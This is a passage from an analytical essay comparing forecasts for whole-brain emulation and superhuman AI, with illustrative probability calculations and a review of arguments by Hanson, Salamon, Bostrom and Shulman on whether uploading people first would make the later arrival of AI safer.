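If they are right, anyone building a human emulation will have to infer the behaviour of nearly all its neurons from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn how to do this from worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, switch neurons on and off to see what each one affects, and then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. With enough data, they could look for rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its connections and molecules. They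 would then map a larger brain in similar detail and apply the rules to it. The work would also show which biological details an emulation can leave out. It would require many more people, because fewer than 500 worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to the report.

The plan depends on whether rules from small animals also hold for people. There is some hope that they do. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that fly circuits are organised in ways that resemble those of mammals, and Shiu's model did well with a single rule for every neuron. Evidence from the worm is less encouraging, since researchers published its wiring in 1986, but Shiu and colleagues cite recent work in which the wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spreads through its 302 neurons.

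Human brains may be even harder to emulate. Mineault points out that brain wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their brains do, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Much of what makes someone a particular person is learned, so rules that worked for flies might produce a functioning human mind without that person's memories or habits.

Checking the result would also be difficult. Suppose that engineers scan the brain of a woman who has died and run the model. They have no recording of her brain activity to compare it with, except perhaps from a few thousand neurons near an implant, so they ask the model about her life. If it correctly describes a childhood holiday that only her brother can confirm, the memory almost certainly came from the scan. If it gets the holiday wrong, the engineers can't easily tell whether the error came from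 the map, the rules or the woman's own memory.

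## What the forecasts say about the order

Most forecasters expect human-level AI decades before the first whole-brain emulation, though the dates for both are partly guesswork. Emulation would probably come first only if AI progress stalled for a long time or the brain turned out to be surprisingly easy to copy.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, arrived at a median date of 2064 for the first emulation. Some later papers credit this date to the 2008 roadmap he wrote with Bostrom, but it comes from the 2014 model. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg's draws six inputs for each run:

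1. The level of detail an emulation needs, which determines how much computing power it takes. The most likely level is the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons.
2. The budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. The future price of computing, which follows a curve fitted to a random sample of historical data. The curve eventually levels off.
4. The year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the 30 years after 2014.
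5. The time from then until scanning succeeds, usually around ten years.
6. The time from the same starting year until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg found this the hardest to estimate and gave it a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

*T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience).

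Suppose that in one run, scanning work starts in 2030 and succeeds in 2041, the neuroscience is ready in 2052, and the computing becomes affordable in 2058. That run's date is 2058, and faster scanning would not have changed it.

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In 20% of runs computers never became good enough, and the 2064 median leaves these runs out. Half of the remaining dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Sandberg assumed throughout that the brain can be emulated.

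The result depends heavily on how he projects the price of computing.

| Projection of computing power | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth levels off (main version) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Growth levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

Surprisingly, assuming endless growth gives the latest dates, because a single exponential curve follows the slow average growth rate of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000.

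Sandberg said readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall* that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies required, and that any of the others might delay emulation. Because emulation must wait until every requirement is met, adding requirements to Sandberg's model could only make the predicted date later.

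### Which inputs have moved

Hardware has changed the most. It was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's successful runs, against 35% for neuroscience and 8% for scanning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on AI strategy, estimates that a brain model with electrically realistic neurons, about the level of detail Sandberg thought most likely, would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, which is within his budget range. If that level of detail is enough, hardware may no longer be the bottleneck. Sandberg's model suggests that emulation will probably never be feasible if it has to track individual proteins.

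Serious work on scanning has also begun. According to Asimov Press, the US National Institutes of Health launched a project in 2023 to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a map of the whole mouse brain by 2033. Sandberg's randomly drawn starting years averaged 2029.

Neuroscience has advanced much less. The main concern in the memo is how the brain learns. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. To find out, they would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly in an intact brain, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. A brain model without the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

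If Sandberg's other guesses stay the same, these developments would probably move his median some years earlier. They also make neuroscience the requirement most likely to be met last. If neuroscience does come last, he pointed out, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

### Later dates for emulation

In his Asimov Press essay, Maximilian Schons says it is plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably "in the next few decades". His optimistic estimate is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years, which could push the date as late as the 2090s.

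Even the optimistic date is for a generic model of a human brain. Schons expects researchers to build the first one by combining data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories. A faithful copy of one person would come later.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expect a longer wait. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) had a combined estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, with a wide range of 2042 to 2207.

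### When forecasters expect superhuman AI

The latest AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because they set different standards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 2047.

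AI Impacts used a higher standard in the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026. It asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave even odds of reaching it by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

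The same survey gave 2098 as the date when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 56-year gap between the two dates is hard to explain. The survey's organisers couldn't fully explain it either. At least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what the researchers expect.

Metaculus has the earliest dates. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Both forecasts are for when a system will pass specific tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts of this kind have moved from about fifty years away to about five, even where the tests involve robotics.

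The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, closely tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long they would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In May METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. At that doubling rate, AI would manage eight-hour tasks about six months later, around the end of 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected this by 2030. Software tasks are only one kind of work, but the comparison suggests that the panel's 2050 date for AGI may be too late.

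### Why none of these is the date of superhuman AI

Independent superhuman AI exceeds the best humans in most intellectual work. The institute's panel defines AGI differently. It requires success in every non-physical occupation, so a system that outdid the best mathematicians, programmers and chemists but was very bad at negotiating divorce settlements could be superhuman without being AGI. But the required skill is only that of a professional at the 90th percentile, well below the best. AGI also has to be commercially available, so a superhuman system that a company kept in its laboratory wouldn't count.

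AI Impacts' standard is so high that AI would probably meet the definition of superhuman above some time before it met that standard. Metaculus' tests may be too easy, because a system could pass them and still be worse than the best humans at much intellectual work. The AI Futures Project's trend is in the length of tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows what length would amount to superhuman ability.

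One recent poll had a separate question about superintelligence, defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes this October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed and 21% expected it in six to ten years, while 22% thought AGI already existed. The sample is too small and informal to support a date, but the answers show how much researchers disagree, even about what exists now.

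80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five groups and concludes that none seems especially reliable. A date around 2035 is a reasonable working assumption for AGI, since it falls a few years after Metaculus' date for its harder test and well before the dates from the two expert surveys.

### Direct forecasts of which comes first

The Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) is about whether emulation will produce the first human-level digital intelligence. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters put the chance at 1%. On a similar question, they also put the chance of mind uploading happening before AGI at 1%.

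A rule in the first question probably lowers the 1% figure. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* has no valid answer if neither technology exists by 2060, so the forecast leaves out worlds in which AI stalls until after 2060, which are the ones where emulation has its best chance.

Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of brain emulations, has bet Matthew Barnett that emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024, the 71 who answered gave Hanson a 3% chance.

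Emulation used to have more supporters. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants from AGI conferences, 46% included emulation in their choices, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

### Working out the odds

A simple calculation shows how the chance that emulation comes first depends on the dates. It illustrates the method and isn't a forecast.

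Suppose the date of superhuman AI follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose the date of emulation follows another, centred on Sandberg's 2064 with a standard deviation of 20 years, which roughly matches the middle half of his dates. Suppose also that the two dates are independent, so knowing one would not help predict the other.

Let *D* be the year of emulation minus the year of AI. Emulation comes first if *D* is negative.

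1. The average of *D* is 2064 − 2035 = 29 years.
2. For independent dates, the squares of the standard deviations add up. The standard deviation of *D* is √(10² + 20²) = √500, or 22.4 years.
3. Zero is therefore 29 ÷ 22.4 = 1.3 standard deviations below the average. A normal distribution has about 10% of its values below that point.

The two dates are probably correlated, because faster computers and better AI tools would speed up both technologies. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of *D* from the 500 in step 2 to 500 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 300. The standard deviation falls to √300, or 17.3 years, and the chance that emulation comes first falls to about 5%, because emulation is less likely to be early while AI is late.

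| AI centred on | Standard deviation for AI | Correlation | Average lead of AI | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10 years | 0 | 29 years | 10% |
| 2035 | 10 years | 0.5 | 29 years | 5% |
| 2035 | 20 years | 0 | 29 years | 15% |
| 2050 | 10 years | 0 | 14 years | 27% |
| 2050 | 20 years | 0 | 14 years | 31% |

The result depends most on the number of years between the two central dates. Moving AI's central date from 2035 to 2050 nearly triples the chance that emulation comes first, while doubling AI's standard deviation raises it only to 15%. Moving emulation's central date forward to 2049, close to Schons's optimistic date, would have the same effect as moving AI's to 2050.

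The last row is close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's view, but both of its central dates are conditional on the technology arriving. If AGI has a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100, and emulation a 20% chance of never arriving, emulation's chance of coming first rises from 31% to about 35%. Emulation is still less likely to come first on that view, but the order is uncertain.

If the AI forecast is centred on 2035, however, the 10% is probably too high. The bell curve gives emulation a 12% chance of arriving before 2040, whereas Sandberg's model gives it 2.4%. Replacing the bell curve with his percentiles, and spreading dates evenly between them, lowers the chance that emulation comes first to about 5%, even without any correlation.

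A different definition of AI can also reverse the result. If we take the 2098 date for automating every occupation from AI Impacts' survey, with a standard deviation of 20 years, emulation would come first 88% of the time. But that date is a poor stand-in for superhuman AI, since a system could be extremely dangerous long before it could do every job.

### What could overturn the order

By Sandberg's median, superhuman AI would have to slip from 2035 to 2064 before emulation had an even chance of coming first. Such a delay is conceivable. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech describes, 52% of researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. The cause of the delay would also matter. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would also delay emulation, which needs enormous computing power, but a ban on training larger AI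 models might leave brain research untouched.

Emulation could also be much easier than most people expect. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* records an argument by Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, that someone might upload a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, might then learn the brain's "structural language" much as it learned human language, so researchers wouldn't have to work out every rule themselves.

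The idea deserves some weight, because transformers have learned many things that nobody knew how to program. But the cost estimate looks far too low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the microscope parts alone for a one-year scan at $1 billion to $2 billion. A transformer for brains would also need many examples of brain tissue matched with its activity, and few exist, whereas language models had vast amounts of text to learn from. McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and researchers may not have mapped even one mouse brain by then.

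A first emulation would still be a long way from mature merger, which has to be in wide use. Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated how many people would be uploaded in the busiest five-year period if someone emulates a whole human brain by 2100. In October 2025 their estimates were below 100,000, though only 52 people had made forecasts. Hardware could also limit the number of emulations. The memo calculates from the *AI 2027* forecast of chip supply that all the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations at once.

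A looser definition of merger could also reverse the order. If using a phone counts, or a patient moving a cursor by thought, merger has already come first, but without the protection it was supposed to bring.

If AI does come first, emulation might follow much sooner than it otherwise would. The memo estimates 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons work, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and another 2 to 4 to scan a human brain. These steps largely have to be done in sequence, so the total would be about 7 to 20 months with superhuman AI and a great deal of money. Schons is more doubtful that AI can speed up such a long chain of laboratory work. If the memo is right, the date condition would be much easier to meet for a first emulation, because other safeguards might have to last only a year or two, although wide use would take longer.

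### The missing forecast for neural interfaces

There are few formal forecasts of when neural interfaces will mature, even though Kurzweil expects merger to come mainly through them. None of the surveys described here includes a question about when an interface will make healthy people think better, or when a large share of the public will have one.

A forecaster could adapt Sandberg's method to neural interfaces that add to thought, but nearly every input would be a guess. Nobody has built such an interface, so forecasters have no trend to extend, whereas emulation researchers can at least track how many neurons they have mapped and at what cost.

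The stages would also have to follow one another. Researchers would first need to find out what limits human thinking, then build a device that overcomes the limit, test it on healthy volunteers, and sell it to the public. If, for illustration, these stages took ten, five, eight and ten years, starting in 2026, mature merger would arrive in 2059. If each stage took half as long, it would arrive around 2043. To reach it by 2037, the early end of the range that Kurzweil's statements imply, researchers and companies would have to complete all four stages in eleven years.

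## Would people be safer if brain emulation came first?

If the forecasters are wrong and engineers upload people before anyone builds independent superhuman AI, merger might arrive in time to serve as a defence. People's safety would then depend on whether the uploaded minds treated everyone else well and handled the later arrival of AI better than ordinary people would.

### An economy of copied minds

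In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson assumes that engineers learn to copy a brain while designing a mind from scratch is still too complicated. He compares copying a brain to moving a program to a new computer without rewriting it.

Hanson expects the most dramatic effects to come from copying. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the hardware for a copy rents for $10,000, and she would think life worth living on another $5,000. She will keep agreeing to copies, which need no childhood or law school, until the wage falls to $15,000. Investors will lend her the money because the copies can repay it. One such lawyer is enough to lower the wage for the whole profession,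 and Hanson thinks a large fraction of all contract lawyers would end up being copies of her. He expects cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

Hanson expects most people who are not copied to live well on their investments, much as he later predicted for people displaced by AI. Those who owned nothing but their ability to work would need help. He suggests taxing uploads to pay for it, though he concedes that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone. Even if all goes well, he expects those who refuse copying to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

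Kurzweil and Musk recommend merger so that people won't end up in this position. People who weren't copied would again be safe only while more powerful minds respected their property, and Hanson thinks the uploads usually would. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people, he writes, but some of their closest friends are tall, and they would have to wonder which group was next. He therefore wants uploads to live, work and trade among everyone else, and warns against treating them as slaves. The comparison works less well if uploads run very fast. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a four-second remark from an ordinary person would seem to last more than an hour, which would make friendship difficult.

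The upload era Hanson describes ends when someone builds human-level AI at a competitive price or learns to redesign the uploaded brains. He doesn't try to predict much beyond that point.

### Four thousand years of research in four

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considers whether emulations could make the AI that comes after them safe. She starts from the fact that a faithful emulation would already have human values, whereas an AI's makers have to put them there. People also know roughly how humans behave, so they could prepare laws and safety measures before emulations arrived.

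Engineers could also test emulations in ways they could not test human employees. They could start the same saved mind over and over, put it in different situations, and give it a sensitive job only if it behaved well every time. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent this. The test subject might well be conscious, and each restart would erase what it had just lived through.

She argues that a lead in emulation could give researchers much more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leader of an AI arms race got emulation four years before its nearest rival, and ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed gives researchers 50,000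 subjective years.

The speeds assume an enormous amount of spare hardware. By the strategy memo's estimate, the world's AI computing could run 5,000 emulations at the end of 2027. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the same hardware could run only five at a thousand times the speed. Computers will probably be much better by the time emulation arrives, but a handful of people thinking for 4,000 years would get a good deal less done than the whole scientific community would in that time. Hanson suspects that emulations could go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. If so, the team would have to keep restarting from younger copies and reading its own notes.

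Salamon warns that a world of emulations is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, so such a world leads either to AI or to a permanent end to AI research. She lists four conditions that would be stable: extinction, totalitarianism, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence that people control, and one that they fail to control. Emulation is a stage on the way to one of these, and she says it "probably" improves the odds of a good one.

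Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants shared her view that emulation would allow a safer start to the age of AI. The poll is weak evidence, since people at a Singularity Summit workshop were not a random sample of experts.

### When rivals speed up too

The extra time helps only if careless researchers don't get it as well. Emulation would speed up work on dangerous AI just as much as work on safety, and safe AI is harder to build because it needs both capability and the right aims. If everyone thinks a thousand times faster, careless researchers will still finish before careful ones, and dangerous AI will arrive sooner.

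Suppose a careful team needs 2,000 years of research to build safe AI, and a careless rival needs 500 years to build a dangerous one. If both start using emulations at a thousand times human speed on the same day, the rival finishes in six months and the careful team in two years. With a four-year head start, the careful team finishes two years before the rival runs its first emulation. To finish first, the careful team needs a lead of at least eighteen months, or fifteen years if the emulations run at only a hundred times human speed.

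A defender of emulation can reply that the careful side is worse off without emulation. Its task is harder, so it now needs far more researchers and computers than anyone trying to build AI quickly. In a race for emulation, both sides want the same technology, and a small lead brings a huge advantage in research time. The winner already outthinks everybody else, so it gains little from building a risky AI at once and can spend a few centuries of subjective time considering what to do.

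That advantage depends on whoever develops emulation first being careful. A small group worried about safety would have to beat every company and government that wanted emulation for profit or military power, which doesn't look much easier than making AI safe without emulation. People also often rush without a good reason. Convincing safety research, done before emulation arrived, might at least make waiting seem respectable to the winner.

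Salamon's abstract suggests a better reply, which would hold even if everybody sped up. Fast emulations would have plenty of time to think but comparatively little computing power for experiments. At a thousand times human speed, a three-month training run would seem to last 250 years. Researchers would probably rely more on theory and less on brute force, and Salamon expects AI designed with a deep theoretical understanding to be safer. Today's language models came out of enormous training runs, so careless developers might gain less from faster thought than theorists would. But if safety researchers also learn mainly by experimenting on large models, they would face the same long waits.

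### Three supposed advantages

In his 2014 book, Bostrom examines three reasons to think that emulations would be safer than AI, and doubts all of them to some degree. He sets aside the danger that work on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, which he calls technology coupling.

One supposed advantage of emulations is that people would understand them better than AI built from scratch. Bostrom agrees that this sounds plausible for a newly made emulation, since people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But he objects that this experience doesn't show what happens when engineers alter the mind to make it cleverer, whereas safety-conscious programmers could design an AI so that they understood how it worked and how it would change. Today's leading models are not much like that AI, because training determines most of what goes on inside them, so his objection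 is probably weaker now than when he made it.

The second is that emulations would have human motives. Bostrom replies that only a very accurate copy may preserve what a person cares about. A cruder copy might do the person's job well but lack their scruples. This could easily happen if engineers lacked data on how some neurons work and filled the gaps by training the model until it performed well, because such training could make the model useful without keeping it true to the person.

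Even a perfect copy might not be safe, because people can be selfish and cruel. Engineers would presumably choose someone of exceptional character, but it's hard to know how even a very good person would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent, in completely unfamiliar surroundings, with a chance to take over the world. If scanning destroys the brain, the first volunteers could also be unusually willing to take risks, which is a bad quality in someone about to supervise the development of AI.

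Bostrom grants that an emulation would at least be more likely to have humanlike motives than an AI that valued only paperclips. He says that how reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature.

The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff. An emulation needs more computing power than an efficient AI of equal ability, so the first emulations may have less spare hardware to spread to. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers, not in quality of thought. Bostrom finds neither reason clear. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on his book, suggests that emulation might bring the faster transition, because progress could be abrupt, with nothing to show until an emulation works.

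A slow takeoff would also make it more likely that several powers would share the world afterwards, and Bostrom is very doubtful that this is desirable. Some supporters of emulation disagree. They argue that people have always lived among minds about as intelligent as their own and have kept one another in check, and that relying on this is more realistic than hoping for a perfectly friendly machine. The argument is reasonable for people who upload, but anyone who stayed biological would be outside this balance of power.

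### The second transition

Emulation wouldn't remove the danger from AI, because it wouldn't make AI obsolete, and researchers could still build AI afterwards. Bostrom expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology. Copies of an AI could pass skills to each other directly, while emulations would have to explain things in words. An AI could also do without the parts of the brain that evolved for hazards no computer faces. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving particular people.

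A world that goes straight to AI therefore passes through one dangerous transition, and a world that starts with emulation passes through two. Bostrom calls the later arrival of AI the *second transition*. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to AI, *e* the risk from introducing emulation, and *s* the risk from AI once emulations exist. People face the risk *s* only if they survive the introduction of emulation, which has probability 1 − *e*. The total risk with emulation first is therefore

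*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Emulation first is safer only if this is less than *r*, which means that

*s* < (*r* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

With *r* = 0.30 and *e* = 0.10, emulation first is safer only if *s* is below 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. If emulations halved the risk from AI to 0.15, the total risk would be 0.235, which is lower than 0.30. If they reduced it only to 0.25, the total would be 0.325, and going straight to AI would have been safer. These numbers, like those in the table, are only illustrations.

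| Risk of going straight to AI | Risk from introducing emulation | Later AI risk must be below | Reduction in AI risk required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 17% |

The more dangerous AI is to begin with, the less emulation has to reduce that danger to justify its own risks. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 60% should accept a 10% risk from emulation in return for quite a small reduction in that risk, while someone who puts the AI risk at 10% should refuse. Bostrom similarly concludes, without using numbers, that emulation first should seem attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

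He does expect emulations to reduce the risk from AI. They would think fast and might far outnumber biological people, so the AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. He doesn't give this much weight, because the AI could still be far ahead. It would matter more if the emulations were also cleverer than most people. The leading group's extra research time would help too. He finds it "very unclear" whether all this would make up for the added risk from emulation itself.

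The result also depends heavily on who wins the race for emulation. Suppose that the risk from AI falls to 0.05 if a careful group dominates and stays at 0.30 if none does. With *e* at 0.10, emulation first would be safer only if a careful group had at least a 31% chance of dominating. If faster rivals raised the risk to 0.40 when no careful group dominated, the required chance would be just over half.

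### Changed values and concentrated power

Emulations might not keep their human values for long. Engineers could improve them the way evolution improved brains, by trying variations on copies, even though the brain's messy architecture, which Salamon compares to "spaghetti code", would make orderly improvement difficult. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most such experiments to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A few might make them more productive, and the experimenters could delete the failures and copy the successes without limit. Unless they also tested for kindness or honesty, they might breed those qualities out. Anyone willing to create and delete thousands of damaged copies of themselves would also be a questionable source of the future's values.

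Competition makes restraint difficult, because groups that refuse a risky software change that raises productivity may no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware. Koene's case for emulation in *Embracing competitive developments* (2011) takes competition for granted. He argues that a mind in a competitive world most needs a consistent system of rewards directed at survival, and that some minds will learn to modify their own reward systems. An emulation that did this could keep the original person's memories and voice but want quite different things.

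A population's values can also change without anyone editing a mind. In Hanson's economy, lenders look for capable people who will accept very low wages and who value life even when it is hard. Only those people get copied, so most minds soon share the values of a few unusual individuals. Hanson thinks that if early uploads have a large enough advantage, copies of the first few dozen people could fill almost every job.

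Copying could also make a government much harder to resist. Shulman describes "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would willingly be deleted for a shared cause. Their leaders could take one mind, test its loyalty exhaustively and copy it to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. A fresh copy would replace each official after a short period of work, before the official's opinions could drift. Each of the other residents might have such a copy watching them. A state like this could enforce a liberal constitution. But dictators now fall partly because their soldiers change their minds, so without that risk the state could also become a permanent tyranny.

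A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by attacking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. No ordinary country would want to win on those terms. A superorganism could restore its dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware, and might see the losses as little different from the deletions it makes on a normal working day.

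This is a serious problem for the argument from lead time, because the careful group can do 4,000 years of research undisturbed only if it stays ahead of everyone else. Bostrom notes that if it used a six-month lead to become a singleton, a single power with no rivals, its emulations could take as long as they liked. But the public would then rely entirely on the good character of whoever ran the group. If the group's dominance cut the later risk from AI to 0.05, but the possibility that it would abuse its power raised the risk from introducing emulation to 0.30, the total risk would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335. That is slightly worse than the 0.30 risk of going straight to AI.

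Shulman suggests a way for rivals to gain time without handing power to one of them. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint teams of copied emulations, some loyal to each side, to watch for breaches of a treaty on dangerous technology. Engineers would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that neither country could use what they had seen to plan an attack. The proposal is ingenious, but the countries would have to agree to it before either had won, and they would need computers that neither could tamper with.

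Computer security matters to nearly every part of the case for emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing the technology openly would make it safer if people can keep computers secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness. A security failure would also be terrible for the emulations. Hanson warns that if thieves stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into slave labour.

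### People with neural interfaces

Most of the advantages of speed and copying would not carry over to people with neural interfaces because, as Salamon says, "your intelligence is stuck running on your brain". Nobody can restart a person with an implant from a saved state to see how they would handle temptation, or run them at a thousand times normal speed. If an interface made researchers twice as productive, a four-year lead would give them the equivalent of eight years' work, instead of the 4,000 years' work that emulations could do at that speed.

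Human values carry over better with a neural interface than with an upload, because the person keeps their own brain and nobody has to reproduce their motives from a scan. Hanson imagines that in the years before uploading, people will be surrounded by "cyborg" additions but remain basically the same people inside, with the same motivations. Their motivations would be less certain to stay the same if the device stimulated the parts of the brain that make things feel worth doing, and keeping them would matter less if the machine part did most of the thinking.

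The new dangers would probably be smaller too, because nobody could fill a profession or an army with copies of one person. Power could still concentrate in the company that made the implants, particularly if it could change the software in millions of them overnight.

If going straight to AI carries a risk of 0.30 and neural interfaces add a risk of only 0.02, interfaces would be worth having first if the later risk from AI fell below 0.286, a reduction of about 5%. Interfaces that helped researchers inspect AI systems faster might achieve that, provided there was some time between the two technologies. There might be almost no time between them if somebody could run the machine part of a superhuman interface without its user.

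## Could research change the order?

The central dates used so far put superhuman AI around 2035 and the first brain emulation around 2064. Anyone who wants merger to come first can try to speed it up or slow AI down. If AI stayed on schedule, researchers would have to do 38 years' work on emulation in nine, more than four times the expected pace. Governments would have to delay AI by 29 years if emulation progressed no faster than expected.

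Combining some slowing of AI with some speeding up of merger looks more practical than relying on either alone. But research that speeds up merger may also speed up AI, and a long halt on AI might have to cover some of the same research.

### Technology coupling

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where work towards one technology also tends to bring about another. In her talk on emulation, Salamon divides the work into three inputs: hardware to run the model, brain imaging to supply the data, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She thinks hardware is hard to influence, presumably because the chip industry is so large. Imaging is easier to speed up because engineers can automate it. She thinks computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help there.

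All three inputs also help brain-like AI. If a neuroscientist works out how a circuit learns, AI developers can use the finding even if no one ever copies a person. Salamon didn't claim to know which technology would gain more, and said she was less certain about this than about anything else in the talk.

Bostrom expects a push for brain emulation to produce neuromorphic AI first, since its designers need far less detail about the brain. He thinks neuromorphic AI might be more dangerous than either emulation or AI built from scratch, because it could be as messy as a brain without having any person's kindness. Pushing for emulation in order to make AI safer could therefore have the opposite effect.

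Suppose extra funding brings emulation forward by *x* years and, through coupling, brings AI forward by *cx* years. The gap between them then shrinks by only (1 − *c*)*x* years. If *x* is 10 and *c* is 0.2, emulation moves from 2064 to 2054 and AI from 2035 to 2033, so the gap falls from 29 years to 21. That would help if other safeguards could hold for 21 years but not for 29. If they fail sooner, emulation still comes too late, and people have lost two years in which to make AI safe. If *c* is greater than 1, the funding widens the gap.

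The size of *c* depends on what people fund. Eth argued in 2017 for nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure activity in parts of a single neuron. Much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale, so he thought emulation was unlikely without them. Neuromorphic AI depends more on general principles and less on detail, so better probes should favour emulation. That seems right, but neuroscientists would also use the recordings to look for general principles. The probes may also be a long way off, because it is still hard to record from a whole mammalian brain.

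### The 2011 workshop

After the 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI safety, held a two-day workshop on questions like these. The participants put the chance of a "win", meaning a good long-term outcome for humanity, at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly.

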